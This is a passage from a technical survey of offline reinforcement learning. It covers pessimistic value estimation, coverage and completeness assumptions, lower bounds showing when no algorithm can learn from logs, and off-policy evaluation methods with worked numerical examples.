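An algorithm that compares the averages picks B, and a pessimistic one picks A. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly larger penalty so that the lower limits hold for both actions at once. The limits become 0.65 for A and −0.48 for B, so the pessimistic algorithm still picks A.

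This penalty shrinks as the number of records of an action grows, unlike the thresholds and penalties in BCQ and CQL, which depend on the action's share of the log. If B's reward stayed at 1, its lower limit would overtake A's after 16 records. Even if the log had unlimited records of A, still averaging 0.7, 21 records of B would be enough.

But if B really does give a reward of 1 every time, the pessimistic choice loses 0.3 per decision. The bound allows this loss because it is twice B's penalty, or 2.7, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. The loss comes from intrinsic uncertainty, which Jin and colleagues prove no algorithm can remove. For any algorithm, there is some problem and some log on which the average shortfall is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. In the example, a world where B always gives a reward of 1 and a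 world where it usually gives nothing can produce the same single record, so no algorithm can determine from the log which world produced it.

Online algorithms often add the same uncertainty term as a bonus instead of subtracting it, so an online agent would try B again and soon learn its value. A pessimistic agent avoids any harm from trying B, but it may never discover a better action.

### From expert records to random ones

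Developers rarely know whether their log is close to expert behaviour or full of mistakes. Rashidinejad and colleagues use single-policy concentrability, $C^*$, to describe the range between these extremes. When $C^*$ is 1, the log comes from the best policy and imitation is the natural method. As $C^*$ rises, more of the log shows other behaviour.

Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the log can fail even when the log is close to expert data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the log, yet this rule earns almost 0.3 less per decision than the best action would, with rewards between 0 and 1. The rule can fail this way because a single lucky record can give a rare action the highest average.

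Copying the most common action avoids that problem. If there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half the log, the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the log grows. With several states, the logged behaviour can be good overall but usually wrong in one of them, and copying repeats that mistake however much data there is. In the worst case, the shortfall never drops below $C^* - 1$, which is 0.1 if $C^*$ is 1.1.

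Pessimism handles both situations when there are $S \ge 2$ states and each decision has no effect on later ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its average shortfall with $N$ records is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

With 100 states and a million records, this is 0.0001 when $C^*$ is 1 and about 0.01 when $C^*$ is 2. The algorithm achieves this without being given $C^*$, and no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. This helps with safety because a developer does not have to guess how good the logged decisions were.

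The guarantee is much weaker when decisions affect later ones. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, 100 states and $C^*$ at 2, and again ignoring constants, the general bound needs about two trillion records to limit the shortfall to 1, when the largest possible return is 100. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of 100 million records in the worst case, which is still a lot for a problem with only 100 states. They believed that a more refined penalty, combined with a technique for reducing random variation in the estimates, would remove most of the gap between the two figures.

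### When the values do not fit in a table

Those results apply to algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. With images or patient histories, the algorithm has to use a model that generalizes from similar cases, and the guarantees then require assumptions about both the model and the log. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of value functions that the model can represent.

Realizability means that the set contains the true values of every policy under consideration:

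$$Q^{\pi} \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Bellman completeness means that a Bellman update never leads outside the set:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi} f \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ and every } \pi, \qquad (\mathcal{T}^{\pi} f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma f(s',\pi) \mid s,a\big]$$

Supervised learning doesn't need completeness because its targets come from the data, while Q-learning computes its targets using the model's earlier estimates. If the model can't represent a target, more data won't fix the resulting error, and later updates build on it.

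A larger network does not automatically solve this. As Che points out, adding functions to the set preserves realizability but can break completeness. Suppose there is only one policy to evaluate and the set contains only its true value function. The Bellman update leaves that function unchanged, so both conditions hold. Adding one wrong function usually breaks completeness, because the update turns it into a third function outside the set.

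Pessimism creates a similar difficulty, because the estimated values may fit the model while the same values minus a penalty do not. Jin and colleagues avoid this by proving their concrete result for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids it more generally, without a penalty on each action.

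For each candidate policy $\pi$, their method keeps every function in $\mathcal{F}$ that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the logged data. It takes the lowest value that any of these functions gives the starting state, and then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\pi}} f(s_1,\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{\pi}$ is the set of functions that fit the log. A penalty at every step assumes the worst about each step separately, and the total may be worse than anything the data allow. This method considers only value functions that are consistent from one step to the next, so it is less likely to reject a good policy out of excessive caution.

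If realizability and completeness hold exactly, Xie and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy falls short of any policy $\pi$ with concentrability $C$ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{F}|\,|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $n$ is the number of records, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of value functions and policies under consideration. The log always covers the policy that produced it, so for the behaviour policy $C$ is 1. The new policy can therefore be worse than the old one only by an amount that shrinks as the log grows. For a hospital that already treats patients reasonably well, this may matter more than a comparison with an ideal policy.

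The method is too slow to use because it evaluates every policy separately. Xie and colleagues offer a practical version, but its general bound shrinks with the fifth root of the number of records instead of the square root. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as much data with the slow method and 100,000 times as much with the practical one. They did not test either version on benchmarks, but later researchers have built on the idea. *OPRIDE* (2026), on learning from people's preferences, uses it as the underlying offline algorithm.

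Che lists combinations of assumptions that are enough to learn a good policy from a manageable amount of data. In the last two rows, "good" means about as good as the policy the log covers.

| What the model can represent | Policies the log must cover | Must the log contain whole episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| True values of every policy | All | Yes |
| Every Bellman update | All | No |
| Rewards and transitions, both linear in known features | One | Yes |
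| Every Bellman update, with non-random rewards linear in the features | One | No |

Some weaker combinations of assumptions are not enough for any algorithm. Che suspected that a log of whole episodes that covers one policy would be enough if the model can represent the values of all policies, but knew of no proof either way.

### From the theorem to a neural network

A guarantee for pessimistic value iteration carries over to a neural network only if the penalty is at least as large as the error. With a table, the algorithm can set the penalty by counting records, but Deng and colleagues note that deep networks have no exact formula for it and that counting every state and action is impractical. They blame poor uncertainty estimates for the failure of earlier attempts at this kind of pessimism.

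Deng and colleagues train several Q-networks and use the spread of their estimates as the penalty. This was not reliable enough alone, so they added a behaviour cloning term that keeps the policy close to the logged data early in training, while the networks are still learning, and then gradually fades. They report strong results on D4RL and prove that a simplified version converges, but the proof does not show that the spread of real networks' estimates is ever a large enough penalty.

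Che finds the same idea in the common trick of taking the lower of two Q-estimates, which equals their average minus half their difference. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.7, the lower one is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. But half the difference is only a rough measure of uncertainty and, like MOPO's penalty, it can be close to zero when both networks have fitted the same lucky record.

### What the guarantees leave out

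Even a valid bound on the shortfall is hard to use because it depends on how well the log covers the best policy, which is unknown. In the 20-choice task, a log with no successes looks the same whether the good sequence is missing from the log or does not exist. Xie and colleagues call concentrability assumptions "unverifiable" for this reason. A developer who assumes the values are linear in known features can instead check whether the logged features vary in every direction. If that assumption holds, such variation is enough for the shortfall to approach zero as the log grows.

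However, if the penalties are valid, the pessimistic value gives the developer a lower limit on the learned policy's average return. In the two-action example, the developer can expect an average return of at least 0.66 from A without knowing anything about B, and could refuse to deploy the policy if that were too low.

Like CQL's lower bound, this limit applies to an average and does not rule out rare disasters. It also depends on knowing how bad a result can be. Suppose the operator of the three-setting machine has never seen a breakdown and assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Eight uses of high will all go well 17% of the time. The lower limit for high would then be 0.42, slightly above the 0.41 for medium after 50 uses, so the pessimistic rule would choose high. With the true range of −10 to 0.9, the lower limits would be about −4.3 for high and −1.5 for medium, so the rule would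 choose medium. But the operator can't learn the true range from a log without breakdowns.

Jin and colleagues also assume that the log comes from the same environment in which the policy will act. The people who collected it may have chosen actions in any way, but each result must depend only on the recorded state and action. This condition fails if doctors chose treatments using information missing from the log. If they gave a strong drug only to patients who looked robust, the drug will appear safer than it is, and more records will only shrink the penalty around the wrong value. The assumption of a shared environment fails if the environment changes after the data are collected. The penalties depend on the number of old records, so they would not grow if a hospital began treating a different group of patients.

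## When no method can learn a good policy from the log

The guarantees for pessimism depend on assumptions about the log and the model. Since 2019, researchers have proved that no algorithm can provide such guarantees under several weaker sets of assumptions. Some of the learning problems used in these proofs are easy for an agent that is allowed to explore.

### One algorithm's failure and every algorithm's failure

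*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) notes that researchers have long known of small problems on which standard value-based methods diverge. These examples don't show whether another algorithm would succeed with the same data. An information-theoretic lower bound does, by showing that unless the log has more than a certain number of records, every algorithm, however much computing time it has, does badly on at least one problem in some family.

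The proofs often rely on the same problem as intrinsic uncertainty: two worlds with different best actions can produce nearly the same logs. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of logs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If each world is equally likely, an algorithm that has to name the right one from a single log succeeds with probability at most

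$$\frac{1+D}{2}$$

At $D = 1/2$, even a perfect algorithm is wrong a quarter of the time.

Theorists call learning sample-efficient if the number of records it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, the concentrability, the required accuracy and the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. The number of records must not grow with the number of states. There are about $10^{30}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, so a learner that had to see each one would never finish.

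### The 2019 conjecture

Chen and Jiang first showed that some form of coverage is necessary. Their example resembles the 20-choice task, which no log can cover well, but has $|A|$ actions at each of $H$ steps. Every path ends with a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$, except for one path where the probability is $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Finding that path takes on the order of $|A|^H/\varepsilon^2$ trials, or about 105 million for two actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An agent that explores freely needs just as many, so the difficulty doesn't come from giving up exploration.

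When the log covers all policies and the model satisfies Bellman completeness, fitted Q-iteration succeeds. Chen and Jiang prove that its shortfall is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of records reaches the order of

$$\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $C$ is the all-policy concentrability and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate value functions. They could not determine whether completeness was necessary. They conjectured that realizability and good coverage alone are not enough for a learner that cannot inspect a state directly and sees only the values that the candidate functions give it.

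That restriction on the learner was there because a learner with a list of possible models of the environment, one of them correct, does not need completeness. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Lower bounds usually rely on exponentially long lists of possible models, but the logarithm of the length is still small, so a proof of the conjecture would need a different idea.

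### Good features and the best possible log

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) study a weaker kind of coverage. They assume that the true Q-values are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the logged features vary in every direction. For a one-step task, ordinary regression then finds the weights. For long tasks, no method can do so with a reasonable amount of data. According to Che, a task of $H$ steps requires at least on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records, which is about 9.8 million for 10 features and 10 steps. Part of the reason is that errors in the Bellman update's targets can grow from about $\sqrt{d}$ at the last step to $d^{H/2}$ at the first, or from about 3 to 100,000 in this example. The main theorem concerns off-policy evaluation, but the result also holds for finding a good policy.

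Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the problems behind this result have few states, so a log that covered every state and action evenly would be enough to solve them. He therefore gave the learner the best possible log, in which a helper chooses the state-action pairs to record. The helper knows the family of problems but not which one the learner faces. For each pair, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had unlimited data. Some problems still require about $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ recorded pairs, where $d$ is the number of features. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and five features, that is 10 billion pairs.

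A case with one feature shows how an exact record can be useless. Suppose the Q-value is $\theta$ times the feature, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a step leads from a feature of 0.9 to a feature of 1. The Bellman equation is then

$$0.9\,\theta = r + 0.9 \times 1 \times \theta$$

The terms with $\theta$ cancel, so the learner finds that the reward is 0 and learns nothing about $\theta$. With one feature, a record from elsewhere would fix this. With many features, the useful records can lie in a tiny region whose position differs from problem to problem. A fixed log would have to cover the whole space to be sure of including that region. For some of these problems, an online agent can find the region easily because it uses each result to decide where to look next.

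Neither result settled the conjecture, because poor coverage could still explain both failures. Logged features can vary in every direction even when important states are missing from the log, and in Zanette's problems no log can have low all-policy concentrability.

### How extra data can hide the answer

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that the conjecture was right. Their Theorem 1.1 states that for every $S \ge 9$ and every $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, there is a family of problems, with a data distribution, such that:

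- each problem has at most $S$ states and two actions;
- the learner has only two candidate value functions, and one of them gives the true values of every policy;
- the all-policy concentrability is at most 16;
- any algorithm that uses fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ records has an expected shortfall of at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ on some problem in the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed constants.

The shortfall is a fixed fraction of the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof shows that $D$ is at most 1/2 if the log has at most $\sqrt[3]{S-5}/20$ records. If the states were the 10-by-10 images, this limit would be about 540 million records, even though the choice is between only two actions.

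Only the first decision matters in these problems. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there either to state X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to state Y, which gives no reward. Action 1 is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of reaching X. Foster and colleagues call these intermediate states "planted". No policy can reach the unplanted intermediate states, which lead to Y or to another state, Z.

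| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged steps from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best first action | 1 | 2 |

Foster and colleagues call the cause of the difficulty over-coverage, because the log contains states that no policy can reach. It works as follows.

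1. The log samples all intermediate states equally often, so it mixes planted and unplanted ones.
2. The mixture has the same totals in both worlds. For X, the total is 1/2 × 1/4 in world 1 and 1/4 × 1/2 in world 2.
3. The value functions do not help to separate the mixture, because each gives every intermediate state the same value. Z pays 1/3 per step in world 1 and 1 in world 2, which makes an unplanted state worth exactly as much as a planted one.
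4. A single reward from Z would settle the matter, but the log has none. Concentrability does not require any, since no policy reaches Z.
5. Two records from the same intermediate state would give a clue. Both end in X with probability 1/32 in world 1 and 1/16 in world 2. With enough states, however, the learner almost never sees the same one twice.

If the log contained only the states that action 2 can reach, the learner could count how often they lead to X. Che compares the problem to a cleaning robot whose log includes steps recorded while it was on a shelf. The robot will never be on a shelf when it is in use, but the learning algorithm cannot distinguish these irrelevant steps from the rest, so they distort its estimates.

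An online agent can tell the two worlds apart by taking action 2 repeatedly. After 100 attempts, it will have reached X about 25 times in world 1 or about 50 times in world 2, which is enough to identify the world more than 99% of the time. The number of attempts needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap between the amounts of data needed offline and online can be arbitrarily large.

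One could object that a real log contains only states that somebody actually reached. Theorem 1.2 deals with such logs. For any $S \ge 9$, $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, and $C \ge 64$, there is a family with $S$ states, two actions, two candidate value functions that again include the true values of every policy, and concentrability at most $C$. The log is a mixture of data that policies could have generated. Any algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least a constant $c'$ on some problem if it uses fewer records than

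$$c \cdot \min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

The construction has several layers of planted and unplanted states. Unplanted states lead to the next layer instead of straight to Z, so policies can reach Z but rarely do, and the log is unlikely to contain its reward. When coverage is good, this bound is weaker than the one in Theorem 1.1. The middle term is only 4 at $C = 64$, but it reaches a million at $C = 640$.

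### What makes learning possible again

Bellman completeness is one remedy, but in this example it would require a very large set of functions. The set would have to include the result of updating world 1's values under world 2's transitions. That update gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones, so each arrangement of planted states needs its own function. With 1,000 intermediate states, 250 of them planted, there are about $5 \times 10^{242}$ arrangements. The logarithm of this number, and with it the amount of data that Chen and Jiang's guarantee requires, grows in proportion to the number of states.

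Better coverage can also make learning possible. Foster and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Xie and Jiang that needs only realizability, provided that the log covers every state that any state-action pair can lead to, reachable or not. Such a log would include rewards from Z. Ordinary concentrability and realizability are also enough if an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

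A third remedy is to record whole episodes instead of separate steps. In the problem from Theorem 1.1, an episode that begins with action 2, passes through some intermediate state and ends in X connects the first decision to its outcome. The learner can count such episodes without recognizing any state. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works in general if the values of every policy are linear in $d$ known features and the log covers all policies. The paper's method can use targets that span several steps, which lets it skip states where a one-step target would not fit the model.

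The amount of data needed is polynomial, as theorists require, but far too large to be practical. Che gives it as roughly $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is about $10^{15}$ for $C = 16$, $H = 10$ steps, $d = 2$ features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The algorithm would also be too slow to run on large problems.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*. They call Foster and colleagues' logs somewhat unnatural because the logs either include unreachable states or stop after the first two steps of an episode. They then construct problems with two actions, complete episodes generated by a single behaviour policy, and concentrability that grows only as $H^3$. The number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with $H$.

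The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Tkachuk and colleagues assume that the model can represent the values of every policy, while Jia and colleagues assume this only for the one policy whose value they want to estimate. Che's tutorial lists the result by Jia and colleagues among those about learning a policy, but the proof concerns off-policy evaluation.

Jia and colleagues also explain over-coverage more generally. When all the candidate functions give two states the same value and each state appears in the log at most once, the learner can do no better than treat them as one state. In the problem from Theorem 1.1, merging the intermediate states makes it look as if action 2 leads to Z 3/8 of the time, although it never does. The log has no data from Z, so coverage that was good in the real problem is very poor in the merged one. Jia and colleagues prove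 that coverage in the merged problem determines how much data evaluation needs in the worst case.

### Knowing the values but not the safe choice

A more realistic log covers only a good policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that Bellman completeness is then not enough for a learner whose candidate functions include only the values of the best policy.

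In their example, the agent first chooses between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ and the other with probability $1/2 + \Delta$. The better action leads to state B and the worse one to state A, both through a large group of intermediate states. In the log, the agent always takes action z in A and B, and z gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. Two other actions are never logged in these states, and one of them gives a reward of $-2$. The best policy gets a reward of 1 in either state, because one of the unlogged actions gives 1 in A. The learner therefore cannot use the value functions to determine which first action leads to B.

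The learner can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records, or 10,000 if $\Delta$ is 0.01. Otherwise it has to find the same intermediate state in two records, which takes about $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$ records, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Until it has enough records for one of these, it can only guess, which loses about 1/2 in reward on average, however small $\Delta$ is. Confusing two actions usually reduces the reward by no more than the difference in their values as the log shows them. A longer version of the problem has a similar bound for logs of whole episodes. The result doesn't apply to the guarantee by Xie and colleagues, which assumes that the model can represent the values of every policy under consideration.

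Liu and colleagues also show that two pessimistic rules can disagree. Suppose two value functions both fit the log. The first gives action x a value of 1 and action y a value of 0, and the second gives x 0.49 and y 0.51. One common rule uses the function whose highest value is lower. That is the second function, so the rule chooses y. If the first function is true, choosing y loses 1. A rule that compares the worst case for each action chooses x and loses at most 0.02.

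Learning becomes possible again if the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best, or if the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy, for example with a KL divergence term. Under the penalty, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of records. But this shortfall is measured on the penalized objective, so a reference policy far from the best one still limits what the learner can achieve.

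In the table below, "best fixed log" means the most informative log that anyone could choose in advance.

| What the model can represent | What the log covers | Form of the log | Enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy's values and every Bellman update | Best fixed log | Separate steps | No | Chen and Jiang |
| Values of every policy, linear | All feature directions | Separate steps | No | Wang, Foster and Kakade |
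| Best policy's values, linear | Best fixed log | Exact outcomes | No | Zanette |
| Values of every policy | All policies | Separate steps | No | Foster and colleagues |
| Every Bellman update | All policies | Separate steps | Yes | Chen and Jiang |
| Values of every policy, linear | All policies | Whole episodes | Yes | Tkachuk and colleagues |
| Values of one policy | That policy | Whole episodes | No, for evaluating it | Jia and colleagues |
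| Best policy's values and every Bellman update | Best policy | Whole episodes | No | Liu and colleagues |
| The same, with a clear best action or a suitable penalty | Best policy | Separate steps | Yes | Liu and colleagues |

Imitation has a similar limit. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) considers a student model that learns only from an expert's answers but cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. The best policy available to the student may give answers that the expert rarely gives. If the expert gives such an answer once in 10,000 times, the student may need on the order of 10,000 examples to learn it, even though the expert is always right. This problem does not arise if the student can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly.

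### Do worst cases matter?

A lower bound proves that hard problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. Foster and colleagues chose their numbers so that the totals in the two worlds would match exactly. In practice, a camera image from a shelf looks different from one from the floor, and a neural network could use the difference. Chen and Jiang also describe a favourable case. If an agent has four actions and sees endlessly varied images of only 100 hidden positions, some log exists with a concentrability of 400, regardless of the number of images. Offline methods have done well on many simulated tasks, which suggests that real problems often have helpful structure of this kind.

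A developer cannot use the log to find out whether a problem is one of the hard ones. In the problem from Theorem 1.1, the two worlds produce nearly the same data, so no test of the data can reliably separate them. Foster and colleagues add that values other than the ones they chose would give a similar result. A developer who relies on helpful structure therefore needs a reason from outside the log to expect it, such as knowledge of the machine or the disease. That expectation is a reasonable basis for a recommendation system, where mistakes do little harm, but a weak one for a hospital if nobody has checked it.

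The bounds also measure the shortfall from the best policy, not harm. In the problem from Theorem 1.1, a cautious learner can always choose action 1, whose reward it knows. In world 2 it would give up a quarter of the achievable value but do no harm. In the example by Liu and colleagues, a learner that copies the log does as well as the people or machines that produced it. A learner does harm when it takes a chance on the unknown option and the result is bad, or when it continues an existing practice that is bad.

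Exploration does not always help either. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs problems with an enormous number of actions that take an online agent exponentially many attempts to solve, even though the values are linear and every state has a clear best action. A simulator that the agent can start in any state would make these problems tractable, so some information is impractical to get even for an agent that accepts the risks of acting in the real world.

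In other problems, acting well requires information that only exploration can provide. Suppose a hospital faces the choice in Theorem 1.1, with action 1 as its standard treatment and action 2 as an alternative that works either a quarter or half of the time. It can keep the standard treatment and never learn whether the alternative is better, or it can give the alternative to about 100 patients and find out. Those patients bear the risk of exploration whether the hospital treats them before training, to improve the log, or afterwards, as fine-tuning.

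## Can a policy be judged safe before it is run?

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well a policy would perform, using data that another policy generated. For example, it might use existing patient records to estimate how well a new treatment would work, without giving it to patients first. If these estimates were reliable, developers could reject a dangerous policy before running it.

### Reweighting the log

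The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps with return $R(\tau)$, the weighted return is

$$\hat\rho(\tau) = R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The average of these weighted returns estimates the new policy's value. The estimate is right on average over many possible logs, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take. The developer also has to know how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action, which is easy for a program but not for a doctor.

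In the log from the three-setting machine, each use is an episode of one step. For a policy that always chooses medium, each of the 50 medium records gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the other records get 0. The estimate is 50 × 2 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.6, which is correct. For a policy that always chooses high, the single high record gets a weight of 100, and the estimate is 100 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.9, although the true average is −1.28. If that one use had ended in a breakdown, the estimate would have been −10. The estimate averages −1.28 over all possible logs, but the operator has only one log.

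The ratios multiply over an episode, so estimates are far less stable for long tasks. Suppose there are two actions at each step, the behaviour policy takes each half the time, and the new policy takes one of them 60% of the time. Each ratio is then either 1.2 or 0.8. The average squared weight, which largely determines how much the estimate varies, grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. Dividing the number of logged episodes by the average squared weight for a full episode gives roughly the number of episodes from the new policy that would be equally informative.

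| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | What 10,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | About 4,600 episodes |
| 100 | 50 | About 200 |
| 200 | 2,600 | About 4 |
| 500 | 330 million | Less than 1 |

This is a mild change of policy. If the new policy instead always took one particular action, as in the 20-choice task, nearly every episode in a random log would get a weight of 0.

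### Models and corrected models

Another way to evaluate a policy is to fit a model of the environment to the log and run the policy in the model. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that confidence bounds from importance sampling need too much data for fields such as robotics. It instead gets approximate bounds by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new logs at random from the records of the original, repeating the model-based estimate on each, and using the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

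Resampling the log to get a range of estimates works badly for rare events, because no resampled log can contain a breakdown that the original lacks. The model predicts a reward of 0.9 whenever the machine's one high record appears in a resampled log, so the range would be narrow and wrong.

Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches. For a one-step task with $n$ records, the estimate is

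$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat Q(s_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction for the new policy and corrects it with the logged rewards. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct. A good model also makes the estimate vary less, because the importance weights then multiply only the model's small errors. Thomas and Brunskill extended an earlier doubly robust method in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and report that their mean squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of existing methods.

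The correction can also make a good model's estimate worse. Suppose an engineer's model estimates the value of the high setting at −1, close to the truth. The correction from the single record is 100 × (0.9 + 1) / 100 = 1.9, so the final estimate is −1 + 1.9 = 0.9 again.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

Since a single estimate can be so far off, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a value that the new policy's average return will exceed with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. They first scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. They then cap every weighted return at a threshold $c$, which can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's scaled value is at least

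$$\bar Y - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ are the average and variance of the $n$ capped returns. A twentieth of the log serves to choose $c$ and the rest to calculate the bound.

Thomas and colleagues tested the new method on 100,000 episodes of a simulated task in which a car must climb a hill within 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible weighted return was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. The new method gave a lower bound of 0.154, with the best threshold at around 100.

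On the machine, such a bound would protect the operator from the lucky record, provided the operator knows that a reward of −10 is possible. The 95% lower bound for always choosing high is below −10, so it guarantees nothing. But the lower bound for always choosing medium, with $c$ at 2, is about −4.2, far below the 0.53 that the existing policy earns. The operator would need nearly 200,000 records to show with this bound that switching to medium is an improvement.

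Thomas and colleagues needed even more data for their main application, choosing advertisements. They fitted a simulator to data from a large company's website and compared two policies over 20 advertisements per visitor. The existing policy produced 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. After 2 million visitors, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data within weeks, which few hospitals or factories could do.

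Testing many candidates also raises the chance that a bad one passes. If a developer tests 20 bad policies at 95% confidence, each on a separate log, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) addresses this with an algorithm that searches for a better policy and limits the probability that the policy it returns performs below a level the user has set.

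### Trial runs during tuning

Researchers who work with simulators can avoid these difficulties by running the policy. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that in many papers on offline learning, researchers do this without counting it as part of the method. They train policies with many settings, such as different penalty sizes, run them all in the test environment and report the best. The choice of settings therefore depends on interaction, even though training uses only the log.

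In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) used another group's published results for the hopping robot to calculate the best return a developer could expect after running only a few policies, chosen at random.

| Method | Policies trained | Expected best of 1 | Expected best of 3 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | 2,179 |
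| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 2,062 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 24 | 78 |

A paper would normally report the last column, where CQL is clearly best. But behaviour cloning is ahead for a developer who can run at most four policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found a similar pattern when they trained CQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning, with the same number of settings each, on simulated trading, energy management and industrial control.

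In a simulator, 30 trial runs use only computing time, but on a physical robot each run would test an unknown policy for the first time, with the same exploration risk that offline training was supposed to avoid. The expected best return doesn't reflect this risk. It counts only the best policy, so it would be no lower if the other 29 policies broke their robots. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure is of limited use where failures are costly.

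Jackson and colleagues separate strictly offline learning, where the developer trains one policy and deploys it unchanged, from versions where the developer chooses among several policies, before or after deployment, or fine-tunes one online. They tested ten algorithms with a fixed number of trials before deployment. For each algorithm and each of nine D4RL datasets, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They simulated tuning 500 times, each time with eight of the 20 policies. They used a standard selection rule to choose which policy to try next, and each trial gave the return from only one episode.

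No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC was best at some number of trials on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. On tasks other than walking and running, MOPO, MOReL and a related model-based method never ranked above sixth and did worse than behaviour cloning. The experiments in their original papers covered only walking and running.

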